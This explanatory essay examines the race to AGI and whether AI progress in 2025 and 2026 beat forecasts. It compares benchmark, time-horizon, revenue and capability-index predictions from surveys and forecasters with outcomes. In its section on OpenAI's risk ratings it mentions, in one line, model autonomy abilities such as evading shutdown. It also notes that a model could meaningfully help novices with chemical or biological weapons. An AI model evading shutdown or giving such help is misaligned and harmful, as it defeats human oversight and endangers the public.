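# The race to artificial general intelligence, and whether AI progress in 2025 and 2026 outran expectations

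## What is the race to AGI, and what would it mean for progress to beat expectations?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes the Claude models and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, and so do Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. People in the field call these firms frontier labs, because they train models at or near the highest capability level of the day. The word "race" fits the way they release products. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, counted four major releases by four labs within 25 days at the end of 2025, each briefly claiming top places on capability tests before the next one overtook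 it. (Language models drafted most of that report, which the research organisation RAND published, and its human authors checked and revised it.)

OpenAI is the most explicit about its goal. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the company intends to build an automated AI researcher, which may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Other labs describe their aims differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. Anthropic has told the US government to expect systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and Meta uses the term "personal superintelligence".

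Early on, OpenAI wrote in its charter that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

### Two definitions of AGI

The same charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI does not specify which work counts, how much of it is "most", or which humans the systems must outperform.

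The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts and skilled forecasters, uses a much more exact definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panellists agree that it exists.

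A lab could plausibly meet the charter's definition years before LEAP's. A system that did 60% of the world's paid desk work better than people would arguably satisfy "most", but it would fail LEAP's test if it still couldn't do the work of tax lawyers or actuaries, if it cost ten times what they charge, or if its maker kept it in-house. The charter may be the harder test if "economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing, because AGI would then require good robots, which LEAP leaves out.

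Published dates differ accordingly. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria that Sarma and colleagues describe as a lower bar than many common definitions. The median LEAP expert named 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of that 17-year gap comes from asking different people, so the effect of wording is easier to see within a single survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports one from late 2023 that asked the question in two ways. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers could not say for certain why they weren't. One possible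 reason is that the people asked about occupations had first thought through particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

Even the form of the question affects the forecasts. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the date with a 50% chance for "every task" 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

Forecasts can also be confusing because forecasters have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the lab that built it, from when it is widely used in products and when it measurably affects jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

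### Measures of capability

Nobody can measure distance to AGI directly, so most forecasts concern narrower things, such as benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. LEAP's organisers put that point at 90% for one hard mathematics benchmark. The practical maximum can be below 100% because some questions are faulty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. It also reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which makes them poorly suited to tracking long-term trends.

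Two other measures stay useful longer. The first is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that take an expert three hours. The evaluation group METR publishes the best-known estimates, mainly for software work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which fixes how sharply scores rise as models improve:

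expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, is at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, is at 150.

### Fast, accelerating, or faster than predicted

"AI is racing ahead" can mean that AI improves a lot in a year, that it improves more each year than the year before, or that it has improved more than forecasters expected. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose an index of AI progress has no maximum score, a gain of ten points or more in a year counts as "fast", and forecasters predict each score one year ahead.

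| Year | Score | Gain | Forecast | Fast? | Accelerating? | Faster than predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | | | |
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 102 | no | | no |
| 2 | 106 | 4 | 107 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 126 | 20 | 112 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 146 | 20 | 150 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 149 | 3 | 147 | no | no | yes |

In year 4 the index gains 20 points, the same as the year before, but forecasters had expected 24. Progress is fast, but it isn't accelerating and doesn't beat expectations. In year 2 progress accelerates, because the yearly gain doubles, but it is still slow and falls short of the forecast. In year 5 progress nearly stops, yet it beats the forecast because forecasters had expected even less.

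Whether progress is fast depends on what it is compared with, and people who disagree about it are often using different comparisons. Showing that progress is accelerating takes at least three measurements, on a scale where a point means the same amount of progress at the bottom as at the top. Raw benchmark percentages don't form such a scale. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. If a lab's models started at 130 on the ECI and gained ten points a year, the formula would give yearly scores of roughly 4%, 25%, 72%, 96% and 99%. A chart of those scores would show a surge followed by a stall, even though the models improved at a steady rate. The ECI is meant to avoid this distortion, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, lists detecting rapid accelerations among the index's uses. But ECI points represent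 equal gains only if the formula fairly describes how scores behave.

The claim that progress was "faster than predicted" is the easiest of these to check, because it requires only a dated forecast and an outcome. It is also the only one that depends on what people believed, so a surprise may reflect a change in the technology or just a poor forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest way to check whether progress beat expectations is to compare the median forecast with what happened. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. This comparison shows the direction and size of the forecast error, but not whether the forecasters had thought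 such a result possible.

Respondents could also give an 80% range, meaning one they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 57.7% of the ranges for revenue contained it. For SWE-bench Verified the median was also wrong, this time too high (88%, against an outcome of 80.9%), but 87% of the ranges contained the result. So revenue was a real surprise, while the coding score was an ordinary miss. Because every range on a question is checked against the same outcome, these percentages measure how surprising one event was, not how well the group judges its own uncertainty. Measuring that takes many questions, preferably on unrelated subjects, and AI benchmarks tend to rise together.

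A forecast on a yes-or-no question can be judged by the probability it gave to what happened. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise the rating. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasting errors, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Here it is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. One bad score is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

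Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for answering 30%, 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering zero. Statisticians call such rules proper scoring rules, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) ties LEAP forecasters' rewards to them.

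Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, and they span decades. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it comes this century. AGI in 2038 would be twelve years earlier than their median, but they gave nearly a one-in-four chance that it would arrive by then. For now, any judgment of whether progress has beaten expectations has to rest on nearer-term questions, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue.

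### Whose expectations

An outcome can beat one group's forecast and fall short of another's, so it matters how each group came to be asked.

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues. These researchers know the technology well, but Grace and colleagues note that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. LEAP draws its experts more widely. Its 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of those invited, and employees of the top labs were under-represented. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both, which hardly changed the results.

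Most of the superforecasters on the panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. It is unclear whether skill at predicting elections and wars carries over to an unprecedented technology. Sarma and colleagues doubt it, because in an earlier tournament superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

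The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey were self-selected and largely junior, and most had seen it on X or in the site's newsletter. Half thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would exist by 2030. The AI researchers, asked nearly the same question in 2023, had said 2047. A result that only matches this group's forecasts may therefore still be far ahead of what most experts expected.

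Lab leaders' predictions come from essays, interviews and submissions to governments, not from surveys. They usually lack a probability or an agreed test, which makes them hard to score. The leaders see models that outsiders do not, but they also raise money on the promise of those models. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much sooner than the median expert expects.

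LEAP began recruiting its sample of the public by inviting about 2,600 Americans who had taken part in the institute's earlier projects. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the US population by age, income, education and party. But these people had already stuck with forecasting studies lasting several weeks, so they have probably thought about such questions more than most Americans, and weighting cannot correct for that.

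## How did forecasts for 2025 turn out?

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the AI Digest survey, which opened at the end of 2024, both produced forecasts that could be checked by the end of 2025. Tournament participants badly underestimated AI progress. The median survey respondent came close on most benchmarks but expected only about half the revenue that the labs earned.

### The 2022 tournament

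The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the tournament between June and October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages and could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

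By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to four AI results that occurred. For a test score, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
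| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which high school students try to solve six very hard problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that unreleased models had solved five of them, enough for an unofficial gold medal, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

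Four misses of this kind are harder to attribute to luck than one would be, but they are not independent. Better language models raised all the scores, and two of the four results are in mathematics.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So their low forecasts for AI probably reflect something about AI, or about what people believed about it in 2022, rather than general pessimism about new technology.

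Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so this is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it would otherwise be. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the bad AI forecasts don't settle who is right about the longer term. A better test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

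### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest took answers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, reproduce the briefing that came with each question, which included the best AI results so far and, for most benchmarks, how well people did. This is how the medians compare with the outcomes that Epoch AI lists:

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
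|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 matches an expert reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
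| Americans who name computers and technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was the closest in the table largely by accident, because it pooled two groups of people whose errors ran in opposite directions. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported that it scored roughly 25% on the benchmark, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. o3 had already passed the lower median before 2025 began.

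The later group may have overshot partly because OpenAI's own testing gave o3 a high score. When Epoch AI ran o3 itself, the best result was 18.7%. The final 40.7% also came from Epoch AI's tests, so respondents were extrapolating from one set of tests and the organisers scored them on another. In early 2025, 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected 65.7%, an even larger overshoot.

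Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was seven points too high. Some respondents reasoned from o3's reported 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues did not accept that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem. They put the December 2024 record at 62%.

The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought labs would be reluctant to publish high scores because these might invite scrutiny. The briefing also gave an outdated record of 35%, when a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

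The outcomes for RE-Bench and OSWorld are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score comes from running Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested the newest Claude and GPT models, which might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from rather different tests. The final score of 72.6% is almost exactly what computer science students scored on the original version.

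Even with these problems, the benchmark results were within the range most respondents thought plausible. Among respondents who gave 80% ranges, 70% gave one that contained the Cybench result, 76.5% did so for FrontierMath, and more than 85% did so for each of the other three benchmarks.

Public concern rose much less than the respondents expected. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and a rise to 2% would have put technology level with crime and education. Epoch AI suspects that many people picked a small round number, so this error may not be good evidence of how they see the world.

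### OpenAI's risk ratings

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Under a policy it adopted in 2023, the company rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before accounting for safeguards. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and evading shutdown. Both ratings rose. So did the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the median respondent had given a 30% chance of rising. OpenAI dropped persuasion, the fourth kind of risk, from the policy in April 2025, so the question about its rating has no answer.

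The Brier scores for the three answered questions are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The 0.49 is for the weapons question, which nearly went unscored as well. OpenAI had changed how it assessed those risks, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous. Without it, the average would be a respectable 0.14. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasts when one disputed resolution changes the average this much.

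The 30% reflected many respondents' doubt that a model could help an expert invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also earn the "high" rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 appears to have done so. The respondents underestimated how useful models would be to novices.

### Why was the revenue forecast so low?

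Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company growing quickly, the December figure is much higher than the year's total, so a respondent who forecast the total by mistake would have been far too low. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, misread the question this way, and her forecast of $17 billion was very close to the three companies' total revenue for 2025. But she concluded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the misreading hadn't caused her error. She had probably just multiplied the starting figure in the briefing, which was already annualised, by the growth she expected.

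The written explanations suggest that few others made the mistake. Epoch AI read all 33 and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify.

A better explanation is that the starting figure was too low. The $4.7 billion in the briefing relied on a report of OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion and closed roughly 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Epoch AI attributes less of the gap to the starting figure. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

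The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, faster than almost anyone in the survey had assumed. The briefing may have lowered forecasts here too, because it quoted OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for 2025. The organisers pointed out that this implied a higher annualised figure by December, but $11.6 billion plus a few billion for Anthropic and xAI is near the median forecast. On Metaculus, where eight people answered the same question in early 2025, the forecast was $16.3 billion. They had all seen o3 by then, but this striking new model had apparently not made them expect more sales.

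Cotra had assumed that people usually underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI is in practice. But she herself slightly overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers also pay for experiments they later abandon. Still, growth this large is hard to explain if models were improving only on tests.

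### Why the tournament and the survey disagree

Part of the contrast comes from how the organisers reported the results. The institute published the probability given to each outcome, while AI Digest compared medians with outcomes. The two can be roughly compared because an 80% range usually leaves out the top and bottom tenths of a forecast, so a high result that someone thought less than 10% likely falls outside it. If each tournament group is treated as one forecaster, three of the four AI results fell outside the superforecasters' range, and only the Olympiad result fell outside the experts' range. In the survey, most people's ranges contained the outcome on every benchmark. The tournament and survey results therefore do differ, but much more for the superforecasters than for the experts.

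The tournament's participants also had to forecast further ahead than AI Digest's respondents, who were looking one year ahead. They forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024, about two years away, and the Olympiad result came almost three years after they finished. Forecasts for the Olympiad became more accurate as the result approached. In December 2024, 15 people on Metaculus gave a median date of November 2025 for the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* Models reached gold four months before that date, in July, but they weren't publicly available and so didn't strictly meet the question's terms.

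However, forecasts can be inaccurate even at short notice. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, a prediction platform. With less than a year's notice, the forecasters expected a MATH score of 12.7% in mid-2022. The actual score was 50.3%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found that Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU the following year were also far too low, while the Metaculus crowd did well with about the same notice. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving reviewed an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI and found no strong evidence that forecasts made two years out were worse than those made within a year.

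Accuracy clearly depended on who was forecasting. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time, but the experts gave the AI results two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. People who follow AI closely seem to have had an advantage, and they made up almost all of AI Digest's recruits. Expecting AGI soon gave no further advantage. Respondents who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

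Forecasting closer to the date and having expertise may both have helped because benchmark records often move in jumps. Later forecasts have fewer jumps left to miss, and specialists hear sooner about the ones that have happened. Google's Minerva model raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% in mid-2022, around the time the tournament's first forecasts were due. In those forecasts, the superforecasters put only a 5% chance on a score above 55% in 2024, and the record passed that level by June 2023. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better just because they had heard about Minerva. The announcement of o3 divided AI Digest's respondents in much the same way. But knowing about the latest jump can also mislead forecasters, as it did those who saw o3's score and then predicted too high a score on FrontierMath.

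AI in 2025 reached levels that would have surprised most people who made careful forecasts in 2022, especially superforecasters. Enthusiasts who forecast one year ahead were not much surprised by the benchmark results, but they were surprised by the revenue. Some people had expected more progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the real pace in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

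## Did progress in 2026 beat the forecasts?

Progress in 2026 beat the forecasts on most measures. Models passed the scores that most forecasters expected in mathematics and programming, in some cases years early, and by July revenue had passed one forecast for December. Forecasts of overall capability and of time horizons were much more accurate.

Most of the forecasts that people can already check come from LEAP, Ajeya Cotra's predictions of January 2026, and a scorecard published in October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in 2025, graded his own forecasts alongside other people's. AI Digest also repeated its survey. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the new questions covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI boosts people's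 work. The survey closed on 25 January, and its organisers cannot score it until the year is over.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath | Cotra | about 80% | 94% (September 2026) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts | 14% | 53% (December 2025) |
| 80% time horizon | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (May 2026) |
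| Epoch Capabilities Index | Cotra | 169 | 166 (September 2026) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion (July 2026) |

### How surprising was FrontierMath?

In mid-2025 the median LEAP expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of the experts expected the benchmark to saturate by then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the experts' median forecast in June 2026 with a score of 87%, and the record had reached 94% by September.

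A simple extrapolation would have done better, but only from the right starting point. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Under the ECI formula, a benchmark score's log-odds equals α(C − D), so a model line that gains capability at a steady rate adds the same amount to its log-odds every year. FrontierMath's record was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025:

log-odds of 2% = ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89

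log-odds of 40.7% = ln(0.407 / 0.593) = −0.38

yearly step = 3.52

forecast for end of 2026 = −0.38 + 3.52 = 3.14, which is a score of 96%

But o3 had already scored about 24% in December 2024. The log-odds of 24% is −1.15, so rising to 40.7% added only 0.78. Another increase of that size would bring the log-odds to 0.40, which is a score of 60%.

The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of scale. Adding percentage points would have given forecasts of 79% from the 2% baseline and 57% from the 24% baseline, so the two methods nearly agree when o3 is the baseline.

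Both 2% and 24% are defensible baselines. The 2% was the best score among publicly available models, and o3 did not come out until April 2025. Starting from 2% treats the jump to o3 as part of a normal year and assumes that 2026 will bring as much again, while starting from 24% leaves the jump out. A forecaster who started from 2% would have found 94% in September roughly on schedule, while one who started from 24% would have expected a much lower score.

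The scores also come from different sets of problems. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems, and Epoch AI later used 290, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The bigger change came on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five deleted ones in the main set, which all the scores above refer to. Eight months earlier, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and allowed for an error rate of 10% to be safe.

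Scores on the new version are higher across the board, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). So part of the rise from 40.7% to 94% came from better marking. An extreme assumption puts a limit on how large that part could be. If every error cost models the point, nobody could have scored above 58% on the old version, and 40.7% was really 70% of the sound problems. The equal-step forecasts for the end of 2026 then change a good deal:

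| Baseline for end of 2024 | Forecast from the scores as published | Forecast if errors capped old scores at 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (best released model) | 96% | 99% |
| 18.7% (o3, tested by Epoch AI) | 67% | 92% |
| 24% (o3, tested by OpenAI) | 60% | 89% |

The correct figures lie somewhere between the two columns, since models sometimes get credit on a flawed problem. A score of 94% by September beats every o3-based forecast in the table, but perhaps only narrowly. If the problems used in 2025 had been free of flaws, the result might have been much less surprising.

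Familiarity with the problems is a less likely explanation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. Fable 5 reached 87% even though Anthropic doesn't have access to the solutions.

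Forecasters also underestimated progress on the hardest problems, which Epoch AI groups separately as Tier 4. The play-money market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* on Manifold used a question from the AI Digest survey. In early 2026, traders gave a 13% chance of a score of 80% or more by the end of the year. Fable 5 scored 88% in June, although Epoch AI had by then also corrected or removed 19 of the Tier 4 problems.

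### Programming, time horizons and revenue

Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from competition programming problems, passed LEAP's forecasts almost at once. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, and Todd puts the record at 53% by the end of 2025.

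Those percentages make the miss look more precise than it is. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the test had only 15 hard problems and that each of the four leading models had solved one of them. A score of 14% therefore means about two problems, 33% means five and 53% means eight. The experts expected models to solve one more problem within a year and about three more by 2030. Their forecasts were clearly too low, but the set is too small to measure how much models had improved. The forecast question also uses the best score on any quarterly set of problems, so one easy set can raise the result.

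The same panel did better on time horizons. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked it to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours and in October considered that on track.

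Revenue again grew faster than most people expected. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September. Cotra had allowed for growth like this. Her median for December, with xAI included, was $110 billion, and her range ran from $60 billion to $300 billion.

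Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 and more than tripled in about seven months. At the same pace, it would pass $200 billion by the end of 2026. Todd evidently doubts that the pace has held, though a lower figure could still fall within the range he gave.

In another result on his scorecard, most LEAP forecasters underestimated how much work generative AI would assist with, but they may have overestimated how fast that share would grow. They expected it to assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The organisers had shown them a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a research paper, but the revised paper implies about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measurement, the share rose by about two-fifths,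 whereas forecasters had expected it to double.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, but his own record is more mixed. Of his five formal forecasts, the two for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were far too low, and the other three are within the ranges he gave. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

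### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model's successor, Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had joined METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

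Cotra changed her mind, but her first forecast had not been shown to be wrong. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year, so we may never know which of her two forecasts was closer.

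She also named ten tasks and gave five of them an 80% chance each of being within AI's abilities by the end of 2026, and five harder ones a 20% chance each, so she expected about five successes in all. She marked them in mid-August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). From the easier group, Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, several AI systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI could probably write a passable visual novel, a simple game in which the player chooses how the story goes. AI looked close to making a coherent four-minute video. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, because she had found no example of it doing so.

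She thought AI had met the spirit of one of her harder predictions, about publishing in a top mathematics or computer science journal, because it had settled more than a dozen open questions. Critics replied that AI might not be able to write the papers. AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.

That makes about four successes with four and a half months left. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also said she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

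Her forecast for the ECI has held up best. The top score was 154 when she made it, and she expected 169 by December. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mid-September, slightly above a straight line from 154 to 169.

### Two common errors

Cotra's ECI forecast assumed that the recent pace of about 15 points a year would continue, and it is on track. For time horizons, she instead started from the average pace since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure a little in case the faster recent pace was real. She abandoned that forecast within weeks.

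Todd identifies the same mistake in his own work. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Among models without that ability, it rose by 6 points a year. In early 2025 nobody could know whether the faster pace would last, and Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. The top score was 154 at the end of 2025. A year later it would be 160 at the slower pace, 164 at the halfway pace and 168 at the faster pace. GPT-6 Astra had passed 164 by September.

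This kind of hedging was reasonable when the new trend was a few months old, but it became harder to justify during 2026. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts that spring still seem to be based on the older pace. An increase from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, close to the average since 2019.

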